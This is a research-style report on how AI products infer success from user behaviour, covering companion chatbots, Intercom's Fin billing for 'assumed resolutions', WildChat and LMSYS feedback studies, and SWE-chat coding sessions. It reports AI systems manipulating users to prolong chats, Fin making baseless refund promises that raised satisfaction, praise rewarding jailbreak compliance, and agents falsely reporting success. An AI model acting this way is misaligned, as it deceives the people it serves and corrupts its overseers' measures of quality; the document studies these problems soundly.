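De Freitas and colleagues showed experimentally that such replies keep people writing. They had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral farewell, participants sent 0.23 more messages on average. When the chatbot answered that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they sent 3.60. Even a needy reply ("I exist solely for you, remember?") raised the average to 0.93. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. The researchers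 also read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply, and in 75.4 percent of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. One wrote, "You can't stop me," and Chai's rule with *K* = 1 would count the reply before that message as good.

Tracking users for longer would catch some of this. In another experiment, people read a short exchange with an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the needy reply and 74 after one in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm. A company that measured retention might learn that the last two replies drive users away. But the promise of one more thing, which kept people writing the longest, scored 43, no worse than the neutral farewell.

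## Customer-service agents: silence counted and billed as a resolution

The company behind Fin, a customer-service agent, counts a customer's departure as a success and charges for it, whereas Chai counted a user's departure against its chatbot. Fin answers questions from the customers of roughly 10,000 businesses by chat, email and phone, usually before human staff get involved. In March 2026 it was handling more than two million conversations a week, according to VentureBeat.

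The company that makes the AI agent Fin was called Intercom until May 2026, when it renamed itself Fin and kept the name Intercom for its help-desk software (Intercom, 2026). Customers on its forum still call the company Intercom, which makes it easier to tell apart from the agent.

The company uses outcome-based pricing, so a business pays for each result the agent delivers rather than for usage or staff accounts. The rule for what counts as a result determines both the success rate on the client's dashboard and the amount on its invoice.

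### Confirmed and assumed resolutions

The most common outcome is a resolution, which costs clients $0.99. As Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a resolution is confirmed if the customer responds to Fin's last answer with something like "OK thanks", and assumed if the customer leaves without asking for more help. Clients also pay $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that they designed to end with a handover to staff, and $9.99 when it finds a sales lead that meets their criteria. They pay for at most one outcome per conversation.

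A customer's silence doesn't count as a resolution if Fin only returned a greeting or if its last message was a clarifying question, because Fin hasn't given an answer. The client isn't charged if Fin detects that a customer is frustrated and hands the conversation to staff. But the client pays if a frustrated customer leaves after an answer, as Sher's page states openly.

That page doesn't say how long the silence must last. Fin's rules for clients who use the agent with another company's help desk set the period at 24 hours after the last answer, and an Intercom support engineer gave the same figure on the forum in 2025.

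The rule for phone calls is looser. Intercom counts a call as resolved if Fin gave the caller at least one answer and the call then ended for any reason, unless the caller asked for a person or hung up during a transfer. A call therefore counts as resolved even if the caller's phone battery dies in the middle of a second question.

The company's own pages disagree about what happens when a customer asks for a human, Fin asks for more details before the handover, and the customer stops replying. *Fin AI Agent outcomes* says that the conversation counts as resolved and the client pays. Sher, in *Deploy Fin AI Agent over chat*, says that it goes to the client's staff and the client isn't charged. Under the first version, the label implies that the customer needed no more help, even though they had asked for a human.

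### One conversation under these rules

In an invented example, a shop charges a customer twice for a coat, and she asks about it in the shop's chat at 10 a.m. on Monday. Fin answers that the second charge is a temporary hold, which her bank will release within three days. She doesn't reply. After four minutes Fin may ask whether she still needs help, but this follow-up doesn't count as an answer or affect the resolution label. By 10 a.m. on Tuesday she has been silent for 24 hours, so Fin records an assumed resolution and the shop owes $0.99.

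Fin's answer was wrong. The shop really did take the money twice, and on Friday it is still missing from her account.

| What she does on Friday | Effect on Monday's resolution |
|---|---|
| Asks for more help in Monday's chat | Intercom deducts it and cancels the charge |
| Opens a new chat | None, and the new chat can produce a second resolution |
| Emails the shop | None, if the email starts a new conversation |
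| Telephones the shop | None, and if Fin takes the call, one answer can produce a second resolution |
| Disputes the charge with her bank, or gives up | None |

A customer reverses the label only by returning to the same conversation. One forum member recalled Intercom saying that it also drops the charge if the customer talks to staff on a different ticket within 24 hours, but hadn't checked, and the published rules don't mention it.

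The deduction is still a safeguard because it applies even if the customer comes back in a later billing period. The observation window for this one kind of evidence is therefore much longer than the 24 hours used to assign the label. The deduction works best for products where customers keep returning to one long thread.

### The case for counting silence

Pedro Tabacof, a principal machine learning scientist at the company, says on the podcast The Experimentation Edge that nobody can measure real resolution exactly, because many people leave without giving feedback. A customer who asks for the returns address and gets it has no reason to reply, as with good abandonment in web search. If the company billed only for confirmed resolutions, it would earn nothing from such answers.

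Confirmed resolutions seem to be much rarer than resolutions overall. One forum member reported that adding better source material raised their confirmed resolution rate from 15 to almost 30 percent. Intercom put the average rate for all resolutions at 67 percent. The difference suggests that the share of assumed resolutions is large, but the figures come from different sets of businesses, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give that share.

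Intercom also has to guard against clients who would avoid paying. If a reply from staff cancelled the charge, a client could have someone step in after every correct answer, before the customer could say thank you. *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025), a client's complaint about the rule, says Intercom gave this as the reason for it. Another client suggested a less drastic protection, which was to let staff replies cancel charges and investigate only the accounts that used this unusually often.

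Intercom argues that outcome pricing ties its revenue to Fin's performance. That is true to the extent that the "resolved" label is accurate. When the label is wrong, the shop may have to pay its own staff as well as Intercom to handle the same problem.

### Complaints from clients

The longest dispute on Intercom's forum is about conversations that staff take over from Fin. One poster, bosbeest, works for a company that makes photo equipment for theme parks, museums and event venues, where a broken printer soon leaves annoyed visitors queuing. Staff sometimes saw Fin give a stressed customer several wrong steps to try, and they took over at once. Intercom still credited Fin with a resolution, because the customer, who was already getting help from a person, had never asked for more.

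Intercom's support engineers first recommended better source material and more detailed instructions for Fin. In reply, bosbeest described a server failure that affected many customers at once and could not have been covered by any documentation. Each time staff wrote to one of those customers, it cost about a dollar. Another engineer suggested putting up a banner and switching Fin off during failures, but later agreed that staff stepping in should count as good judgement and not be penalised.

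At an event on 21 May 2025, Intercom announced that a staff reply after Fin's answer would cancel the charge. By 4 June it had withdrawn the statement as a mistake, in a second thread started by bosbeest (2025), *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. According to Intercom's current help page, these conversations still count as resolutions unless Fin said it had no answer or the customer asked for more help.

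In the same thread, bosbeest reports that Fin took part in 40 tickets over four weeks and marked 16 as resolved, but bosbeest judged that nine of those 16 hadn't been solved. That leaves seven real resolutions, or 17.5 percent of the tickets instead of 40 percent. Bosbeest's own figure is 12.5 percent, which doesn't match the counts. If the company paid for all 16, each real resolution cost it $2.26.

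Wright (2026), another client, reports in *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved* that many conversations assumed resolved after the customer went silent were not, mostly those with complex or personal questions. Wright instructed Fin to pass inactive customers to staff, but Fin then stopped answering even basic questions and sent everyone to staff.

Confirmed resolutions can be wrong too. In *Is there a way to make FIN AI to not abruptly close*, aestandante (2026) reports that customers answered "ok" or "got it" while they still had questions, and Fin closed the chat. Intercom replied that this is expected behaviour. In ordinary conversation, "ok" often means only that the other person can go on.

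One client, whose business had about 2,000 conversations a month, audited Fin's resolutions and typically found only a handful in which the customer was still struggling. The client blamed the customers for most of those, because it thought Fin had given a good answer that they had ignored or disliked, and called the charges a cost of doing business.

These reports can't establish a general error rate. People with a grievance are more likely to post, and bosbeest's 16 tickets come from one company with unusually urgent hardware problems. The client that reported few errors judged success partly by whether Fin's answer was good, which is a more lenient standard than whether the customer's problem went away. Bosbeest and this client could both be describing their own business accurately.

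### Measuring who comes back

A better check would be the recontact rate, the share of resolved conversations after which the same customer gets in touch again within a set time. On 15 May, Osmundsen (2026) asked Intercom in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* to report this rate, counting customers who open a new conversation within a period the client chooses. Osmundsen wanted it for confirmed resolutions too, because a customer may say that an answer was perfect and later discover that it didn't work. Intercom marked the request as "Released" on 23 June without saying in the thread what it had released.

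A report based only on Intercom's records would still miss customers who phone through another system. In August, evidueMaker (2026) asked in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* whether any client had matched Fin's resolutions against email and phone records, and whether the share of returning customers was closer to 2 or 20 percent. evidueMaker disclosed that they were considering building a product for this. The thread ran until November, and nobody gave a rate.

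One participant did explain how to calculate it:

1. Export Fin's resolved conversations with each customer's email address or account number and the time of resolution.
2. Export the contacts from every other channel and put email addresses and phone numbers in the same format.
3. Match the records by customer, because a conversation number doesn't carry over to another channel.
4. Flag any new contact within 72 hours, then repeat with seven days to see how much the figure changes.
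5. Read a sample of the flagged contacts to separate returning problems from new ones.

The last step can change the result a lot. Suppose 120 of 1,000 customers whose cases were marked resolved return within a week, and a reviewer who reads a sample of 50 of those returns finds that 20 are about the same problem as before. The estimated rate of unsolved problems is then 4.8 percent rather than 12. This estimate is still too low if some customers gave up or still believe a wrong answer.

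Recontact is a particularly slow test when Fin can take actions, such as issuing refunds. Another participant pointed out that a customer can leave happy after Fin says a refund is on its way, whether or not the payment system received the request. The direct test compares Fin's messages with the payment records and flags every promised refund missing from them. This doesn't depend on the customer noticing, and the client already has the data.

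### Resolution rate as a target

A wrong label also matters inside Intercom, because resolution rate helps decide which version of Fin customers talk to. *Finetuning Retrieval for Fin* (Patel, 2025) calls it the primary success metric in two A/B tests of a model that finds relevant help articles. *How We Built a World-Class Reranker for Fin* (Yarullin, 2025) describes a 1.5-million-conversation test of a model that ranks those articles. Both new models significantly raised the rate. Intercom also compared resolution rates and customer satisfaction in A/B tests of different OpenAI models, according to OpenAI.

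Patel concludes that the improvement means hundreds of thousands more users get their issues resolved, but the test measured an increase in conversations labelled as resolved. The improvement is probably real, because the new model was also much better at finding relevant articles in separate tests. The label alone would be weaker evidence of improvement if a change affected how Fin talks to people.

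Asking clarifying questions can lower an agent's count of assumed resolutions. Suppose 100 customers each read one message from Fin and then leave, whatever it says. A version that answers all of them gets 100 assumed resolutions. A version that asks 30 of them a clarifying question gets 70, though it may be more careful. Tabacof says the rate of questions has a huge effect on some metrics, so his team checks it when a test result looks bad.

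Tabacof also warns that a version could raise the number of customers who leave without raising the number whose problems are solved. The company therefore tracks other measures alongside resolution rate, including positive feedback, customer satisfaction and hallucinations (statements the model made up). It doesn't count a resolution if the customer left after giving negative feedback.

Two of its experiments show why positive feedback isn't enough. In one, the team deliberately slowed Fin's replies. Tabacof expected more people to leave, but positive feedback also rose slightly, and he had to repeat the experiment before his manager would believe it. The answers were no better, and his best guess is that a slower agent seems to be working harder. A customer who gets an answer and leaves because of the delay can count as a success, unlike on Chai's app.

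In the other experiment, the team gave Fin more of the conversation history to use when writing answers. Positive feedback rose sharply, but so did hallucinations, including promises to process refunds that Fin had no basis for making. The team noticed the hallucinations because it uses language models to check answers for them. It rewrote Fin's instructions to prevent the new errors and ran the test again. The additional hallucinations disappeared, and so did half of the gain in positive feedback, by Tabacof's rough estimate. This fits the simplest explanation, that customers liked being told they would get a refund, though the new instructions may have changed other things.

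A customer who believes a false promise from Fin may thank it, which counts as a confirmed resolution, or leave quietly, which counts as an assumed one. If the team had chosen between versions by customers' reactions alone, it would have released the one that made more false promises.

It is less clear whether resolution labels also train Fin's models. The two search models from 2025 learned mainly from another language model's judgements of which articles were relevant. Yarullin used confirmed resolutions only in a test set, where the ideal ranking put articles that Fin had cited in a confirmed answer at the top.

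Fin Apex 1.0, which began writing most of Fin's answers in March 2026, may be different. VentureBeat reports that Intercom trained it with reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) "grounded in real resolution outcomes". Fin had earlier announced that its custom models would learn from every successful resolution. Neither source says whether a silent customer counts as a success in training. This is the most important missing detail, because rewarding assumed resolutions would directly favour answers after which people stop writing.

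The company judged Apex 1.0 partly by the same label. Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* reports that one large gaming client's resolution rate rose from 68 to 75 percent with the new model. For Apex 2.0, Fin instead advertises 8.6 percent more confirmed resolutions and 16.5 percent fewer hallucinations than its predecessor. Confirmed resolutions are a better basis for comparison because they exclude silent customers, but they still include customers who thank the agent for a false promise.

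### Comparing rates between dates and vendors

A resolution rate can also rise because the company changes what it divides by. In *Update to Fin performance metrics*, Sher describes a change in summer 2026 that removed conversations in which Fin never had a chance to answer. In her example, Fin is active in 750 conversations, can answer in 500 and resolves 250. The change raises the rate from 33 percent to 50 percent, while the number of resolutions and the bill stay the same. The new rate is a reasonable measure of how Fin does when it can answer, but a client who compares it with last year's figure could wrongly conclude that Fin has improved.

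Comparing vendors is harder still. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* warns that two vendors can both claim 80 percent automation even though one counts conversations that never reached a human and the other counts solved problems. Fin's own rule falls between the two, because an assumed resolution requires an answer but no evidence that the answer worked.

A vendor could instead wait until a conversation has been inactive for some time, then have a language model judge from the transcript whether the agent solved the problem. The model could reject an answer about delivery times when the customer had asked about a double charge. The case of the customer who bought the coat would be harder to judge, because the transcript contains a relevant, plausible answer and no complaint. A judge that requires hard evidence, as Anthropic's does for Claude Code, would need the shop's payment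 records to count her problem as solved.

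## ChatGPT conversations: what re-prompts and silence turned out to mean

Companies rarely publish the conversations behind their success rates, so outsiders can't check which ones were counted as successes. But two large collections of chatbot conversations are public. Researchers have used them to estimate how many of the conversations that users left without comment had failed, and to test whether a model can learn from what users type after a bad answer.

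### Two public logs

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the first, *WildChat*, by giving people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their transcripts. It has 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and a larger version, WildChat-4.8M, continues to the summer of 2025. Researchers can link a user's conversations only through a scrambled IP address, so someone who gives up and tries again from another network looks like a new user. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes of non-conversational traffic late in the larger version, and used only conversations from before September 2024.

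The second collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, has a million conversations with 25 models. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), the conversations come from a demo of the open model Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out that people use the site mainly to evaluate models, so WildChat is closer to everyday needs.

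### How many silent endings hide a failure

Potts and Sudhof used WildChat to estimate how common the walkaway and the confidence trap are. They drew a random sample of 100,000 English conversations after removing immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are much weaker than current models.

Language models labelled the conversations in two stages. First, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read each transcript and tagged it with any of 63 signals, such as a factual error or a user repeating a request. Then Opus 4.6, given only a short report of those tags, labelled whether the conversation contained a failure and whether the user had reacted to it.

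Opus found a failure in 62,557 conversations. In 12 percent of these, the failure was visible, meaning the user corrected the AI, complained or restated the request. In 79 percent, it was invisible because the user gave no clear sign of a problem. The other 9 percent were mixed, where a user might, for example, correct one error and miss another.

The walkaway was the most common kind of invisible failure. Opus had instructions to look for an unmet goal, an inadequate final answer and no further message, which fits the developer who gave up on the sales tax bug. The confidence trap, which fits the developer who believed the false report, was also among the three most common kinds, as was the "silent mismatch", a plausible answer to a question other than the one the user meant. Each of the three outnumbered all the visible failures. A conversation can have several of these labels, so the counts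 don't show how many silent users gave up and how many were misled.

The 79 percent is partly due to how short the conversations are. In 63 percent of them, the user sent only one message. Someone who never writes again can't complain, so a failure in such a conversation is almost certain to count as invisible. Where users wrote more than once, half of the failures were invisible.

Potts and Sudhof's figures imply that single-message conversations account for most of the invisible failures, although the paper concludes that they don't. Only about 37,000 conversations had more than one user message. Even if all of those had failed and half of the failures were invisible, they would account for 18,500 of the 49,368 invisible failures, leaving more than 30,000 in single-message conversations.

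To test whether better models would change these results, the researchers had four newer ones, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 single-message requests from the log. Failures fell from 41.7 percent for the original answers to under 10 percent. Most of the remaining failures were invisible, but no user saw the new answers, so none could have objected to them or walked away. Opus, which also labelled the answers, still used the walkaway as one of its three most common labels. In this test, the label can only mean that an answer looked inadequate.

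The models also often disagreed about which conversations were walkaways. When Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read the transcripts directly, they agreed only 49 percent of the time, little better than chance. They agreed 91 percent of the time when both worked from tag reports, which is why Potts and Sudhof chose the reports. But two models that read the same summary can agree and both be wrong, and the published scores measure only agreement between models.

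Both researchers work at Bigspin AI and recommend that product developers use their categories to monitor failures, so a high count of failures that ordinary monitoring misses is in their interest.

The result for longer conversations is the most useful because those users had shown they were willing to write again. If the labels are roughly right, counting complaints misses about half of the failures even in these conversations. This doesn't show that silence usually means failure. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, which studied the same log, says praise is rare because users often end the conversation once they are satisfied. Neither team could ask the users, as Microsoft's researchers had asked people who abandoned searches.

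### Which users complain

Some users are much more likely than others to make a failure visible. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) applied the same failure labels to about 27,000 conversations from the larger WildChat log. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded how skilfully the user worked with the AI, on a four-level scale. The main results exclude two unusual groups of conversations, one that used a viral prompt for the image generator Midjourney and one that seems to have come from a bot in a gaming chat.

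| | Most skilled users | Least skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 64% | 24% |
| Share of those failures that were visible | 59% | 12% |
| Average task complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

Skilled users had more failures because they attempted harder tasks, and they also objected when something went wrong. A company that counted only visible failures would find them in about 38 percent of skilled users' conversations and 3 percent of the least skilled users'. That is a thirteenfold difference, although the skilled users' overall failure rate was less than three times as high. If a product attracted many beginners, its visible failure rate could therefore fall even if the product had not improved.

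The grading method creates part of this pattern. It treats refining an answer over several messages as a sign of skill, and people who do that also make failures visible. The skill grade still predicted visible failures after the researchers controlled for conversation length, task complexity and the number of skilled behaviours. But the grade and the failure label both come from models reading the same transcript.

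In the earlier study, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often spot a mistake by running the code. The walkaway was most closely associated with the least skilled users.

### Telling a complaint from a new request

When a user does write again, an analyst has to decide whether the message is a comment on the last answer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted such comments into five categories. One of the three researchers read the first 300 LMSYS conversations with more than one turn and set aside those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223 conversations, 77 contained a total of 101 cases of feedback.

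| Category | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Points out an error without a correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praises the answer | "Thank you" | 9 |

Praise is rare, and the researchers suggest this is because users may get a better answer by correcting a model but not by thanking it. They left out a category from earlier work, in which the user ignores an error and continues, because such a message contains no feedback. This makes sense for collecting feedback, but it means the data omits any error the user doesn't mention.

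Estimates of how common feedback is vary enormously:

| Source | Unit | Share with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| WildFeedback dataset, cited by Sharma and colleagues | All ChatGPT conversations in the sample | Under 4% |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | LMSYS conversations with more than one turn | 35% |
| *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* | WildChat messages after the first | 38% |
| Liu and colleagues | Users' second messages in 34 WildChat conversations | 88% |

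These figures have different denominators, because the first includes conversations where the user wrote only once and so couldn't comment on an answer. Definitions also differ. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback because the first plot didn't fully meet the request. Another analyst could treat that message as the next step in a conversation that is going well.

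Two studies found that feedback becomes more common as a conversation goes on. Liu and colleagues labelled every follow-up in 109 conversations by hand. In WildChat, 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn onwards contained feedback. Almost all of the feedback in both logs was negative. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, GPT-4o classified 83 percent of messages after the fifth turn as new attempts at the same task with some feedback. This is to be expected if users who are satisfied early tend to leave, but it also means a company learning from follow-ups learns mostly from its most difficult conversations.

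Models are not very good at detecting feedback. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini whole conversations, along with instructions and worked examples. It found only 36 percent of the messages that contained feedback, and only 61 percent of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. When given short extracts that always ended in feedback, it found 69 percent.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an older open model, Mixtral, which flagged 134 passages, 58 of them correctly. Some of its mistakes were debatable. In one conversation, a user asked how the model worked and then whether they could make it on their own computer. Mixtral classified the second question as a request for clarification, and the human reader classified it as a new request. Newer models would probably do better, but what should count as feedback would remain unsettled. Even two researchers on Liu's team, using the same guidelines,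 scored only 0.60 for agreement on the exact category, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Praise for breaking the rules

Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 requests that led to praise with 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 random ones, in each log. In LMSYS, the praised group had the lowest average quality score, 0.18 compared with 0.31 for random requests, even though users had said outright that the answers were good.

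The researchers read these requests and found that many came from users trying to jailbreak the model, or get it to do something its developers trained it to refuse. When the model complied, these users praised its answer to get it to go further. Training on praise from LMSYS would therefore sometimes reward a model for complying with jailbreaks.

This is partly because many of the site's visitors come to test models. In WildChat, requests that led to praise scored slightly higher than random ones (0.33 vs. 0.31), perhaps because users were grateful for good answers to difficult, specific questions. These requests were also slightly more toxic than random ones, as in LMSYS.

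If users mostly complained about proper refusals, training on their complaints would discourage those refusals. Liu and colleagues found little sign that users did this. Refusals made up less than 3 percent of answers in every group and were about as common before complaints as before praise.

### Training on complaints

In the first attempt to train on this kind of feedback, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three small models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. In blind comparisons, a human judge preferred the trained versions' answers 69 to 81.5 percent of the time. But the untrained versions were raw language models that hadn't been taught to hold a conversation, so almost any good set of chatbot answers might have improved them.

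Liu and colleagues ran a harder test, which separated the content of a complaint from the fact that the user had complained. They collected requests that had led to complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of new answers, one from the original request alone and one from the request, the failed answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers. For comparison, they also trained on new answers to randomly chosen requests and tried KTO, a method that uses each reaction only to label the original answer good or bad.

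They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers. These are the results for training on WildChat (the two benchmarks use different scales):

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
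| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Good and bad labels only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench. On WildBench, it did worse than imitating GPT-4o-mini's answers to random requests, and Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. With complaints from LMSYS, the WildBench results were similar, and the advantage on MT-Bench held for Vicuna but not for Mistral.

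One explanation that Liu and colleagues offer is that complaints help with easy tasks but not hard ones. Another is that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, while training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) describes a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. A model trained on that follow-up could learn to answer the first message with a vegan recipe, adding a condition that most people asking for pasta don't want.

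### Methods that learned from follow-ups

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* also reports training on WildChat, with better results. It used only follow-ups that gave the model some direction. About 7 percent of follow-ups repeated a request without feedback. One user, for instance, asked for prompts for designing a phone wallpaper, then sent the same request with only the word "Best" added. The paper treats such repeats as a sign of dissatisfaction, but its rewriting method leaves them out because they don't explain what was wrong. Typed repeats are the closest thing in WildChat to presses of Chai's retry button, which Chai did use as a label.

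For a follow-up with feedback, the method works as follows:

1. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, revises the unsatisfactory answer in light of the user's message. Its instructions require it to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise.
2. A reward model scores both versions, and the researchers discard the revision if it scores lower than the original. They also remove pairs that show signs of an unclear request.
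3. Training teaches Llama to prefer the revision to the original. During training, Llama also sees a short summary of that user's preferences, drawn from their past conversations.

When a request had no follow-up, the researchers didn't try to interpret the silence. Instead, Llama wrote 64 answers, and a reward model given the user's preferences picked the best and worst as a training pair.

The rewriting method was tested on conversations from 100 WildChat users, with OpenAI's o3 judging each answer as that user might. Llama's answers beat ChatGPT's original ones 31 percent of the time before training and 55 percent afterwards, with the user's preferences supplied in both cases. Most of this gain depended on filtering, without which training raised the win rate by only 2.5 points instead of 23.4.

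The user's own words contributed less than these figures suggest. For comparison, the researchers also trained on new answers that Llama wrote without seeing the complaint. Against that baseline, the complaints added only 0.5 points on AlpacaEval and 1.2 on Arena-Hard, two standard benchmarks. They added 7.6 points in the test with WildChat users, where the judge took each user's preferences into account. This fits the vegan recipe example, since a complaint can reveal a lot about one user but be of little use for everyone else.

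Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid sorting follow-ups into good and bad. Their method compares how likely the model finds each token (word fragment) of an answer before and after it reads the user's next message:

*A* = log( *P*(token, given the conversation and the follow-up) / *P*(token, given the conversation alone) )

Training makes tokens with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. In the paper's example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. Given the complaint, the model assigns lower probabilities to the words after "YES". If the probability of one of them falls from 0.5 to 0.05, *A* is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training discourages that word. If the user changes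 the subject instead, the probabilities should stay nearly the same, so *A* stays near zero and the model learns little.

The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a curated part of WildChat. They dropped about 6,000 others because the user never wrote again. Most of the gains were small. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3 to 51.9 percent. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more, from 37.9 to 46.1 percent, but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding questions.

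### Corrections that judges miss

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) argue that complaints are more useful than Liu's results suggest, because the models that grade the answers often fail to notice a correction. To test this, they planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult requests. In one case, they removed the condition from a database command, so it would delete every user account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to repair the answers, with and without a simulated user's explanation of what to fix. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints.

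| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Even a message that only said the answer was wrong raised the share of planted errors that the models fixed, by about 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. A complaint without a correction therefore still provides some evidence, though it is weak.

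The researchers then used a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge which of the two repaired answers was better. When only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge should have chosen it. For real complaints, it did so in only 34 percent of Gemini's cases and 54 percent of Qwen's. The researchers found that revisions made without feedback changed style more often, and concluded that the judge favours such changes over corrections of substance.

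This could explain part of Liu's negative result, because Liu and colleagues also used models to compare answers. The evidence is much stronger for planted errors than for real complaints. Another model judged whether each repair had worked, and its agreement with a human annotator was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints. The check also covered whether the new answer addressed the user's message, which favours an answer written with access to that message. The researchers didn't train any models, so they haven't shown that better judges would reverse Liu's WildBench scores.

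### Why some attempts worked

Liu and colleagues used the content of complaints and still got worse results on WildBench, so using that content wasn't enough on its own. They trained on complaints that GPT-4o-mini had detected, many of them probably false alarms, and didn't check whether each new answer was an improvement. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* did filter its new answers this way. That is the clearest difference between the studies, and the paper's test without filtering is the most direct evidence that it matters. The studies also used different models, training methods and benchmarks, so filtering may not explain the whole difference in results.

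Separating complaints that apply to everyone from those that apply to one user also helps. For their test with real complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) had a model keep only feedback that should apply to anyone who asks the same question, and it kept 47.9 percent. The Meta team instead gave its model a summary of each user's preferences, so that it could learn, for example, that one person wants vegan recipes. Liu and colleagues neither filtered feedback this way nor gave their model users' preferences.

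Filtering can discard real corrections if judges fail to recognize them. If a reward model gives higher scores to polished wording, the filter could discard a plain revision that fixes the user's problem and keep a better-written one that doesn't. A company could reduce this risk by checking revisions in a way that doesn't rely on a model's scores, such as running the code.

These training methods also depend on users noticing errors. If a user believes a false answer, a method that learns only from complaints won't correct it, and one that rewards praise may reinforce it.

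## Coding-agent sessions: pushback, discarded code and false reports of success

Unlike most chat conversations, a coding session leaves evidence of whether the user kept or discarded what the agent produced. *SWE-chat*, a public collection of real coding-agent sessions from researchers at Stanford, makes it possible to compare the code an agent wrote with the code the user kept, and what the agent reported with what it did. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions, more than three times as many as the first release in April.

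### Where the sessions come from

The sessions come from developers who installed an open-source tool from Entire.io. The tool records every prompt, reply and tool call. When a developer commits code, the tool links the record to that commit and marks which committed lines the agent wrote. Developers who agree to share their records store them next to their code in public GitHub projects, where the researchers' program finds and downloads them.

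The September version covers 589 users and 707 projects. About 69 percent of the sessions come from Claude Code, and 16 percent come from Entire.io's own codebase. The dataset contains no private company code and over-represents early adopters.

A developer who gives up on the agent's work and commits nothing leaves no record in the dataset, which is its most important gap for measuring success. The developer with the sales tax bug who closed the window and decided to write the fix herself could therefore be missing.

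### Three results that seem to conflict

*SWE-chat* reports three figures that are hard to reconcile at first sight:

- 87.5 percent of sessions have a success score of at least 50 out of 100.
- In Claude Code sessions, users interrupt the agent or push back on 50.2 percent of prompts.
- Only 59.4 percent of the code that agents write ends up in a commit.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the success scores after reading each conversation with a summary of the tool calls and any commits. A score in the fifties or sixties means that the agent made real progress but left a significant part unfinished or a known defect in place. The user's main goal counts as met only at 70 or above, so calling 87.5 percent of sessions successful would be too generous. Two of the researchers scored 100 sessions by hand and gave 88 of them at least 50. They ranked sessions similarly (a correlation of 0.76) but often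 disagreed about the exact score.

A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, classified each follow-up message, using the conversation before it, as correcting the agent, rejecting its work, reporting a failure or carrying on. Users pushed back in one of the first three ways after 45.7 percent of prompts, and stopped the agent mid-task on another 4.5 percent. The model's labels matched the researchers' own 79 percent of the time on whether a message was pushback at all. A larger model reached 83 percent, but it would have cost far more to run on whole transcripts.

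To measure how much of the agent's code was committed, the researchers replayed every edit in order and tracked each line the agent wrote. They then divided the number of these lines in the commit by the total the agent had written, including lines it later replaced.

A single successful session can produce all three results. Suppose the agent writes 100 lines to fix the sales tax bug. The developer replies that it missed discounted orders, and the agent replaces 20 of the lines with 20 new ones. She asks what one function does, gets an answer, deletes 30 lines of debugging code and commits the other 70. She has a working fix, so a judge might give the session 85. One of her two follow-ups was pushback. Of the 120 lines the agent wrote, 58 percent survived.

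### Why pushback is a poor label for a failed session

A pushback message shows that the user wanted something different at that moment, but it doesn't show how the session ended. Users who push back are still working with the agent, and those who have given up may write nothing.
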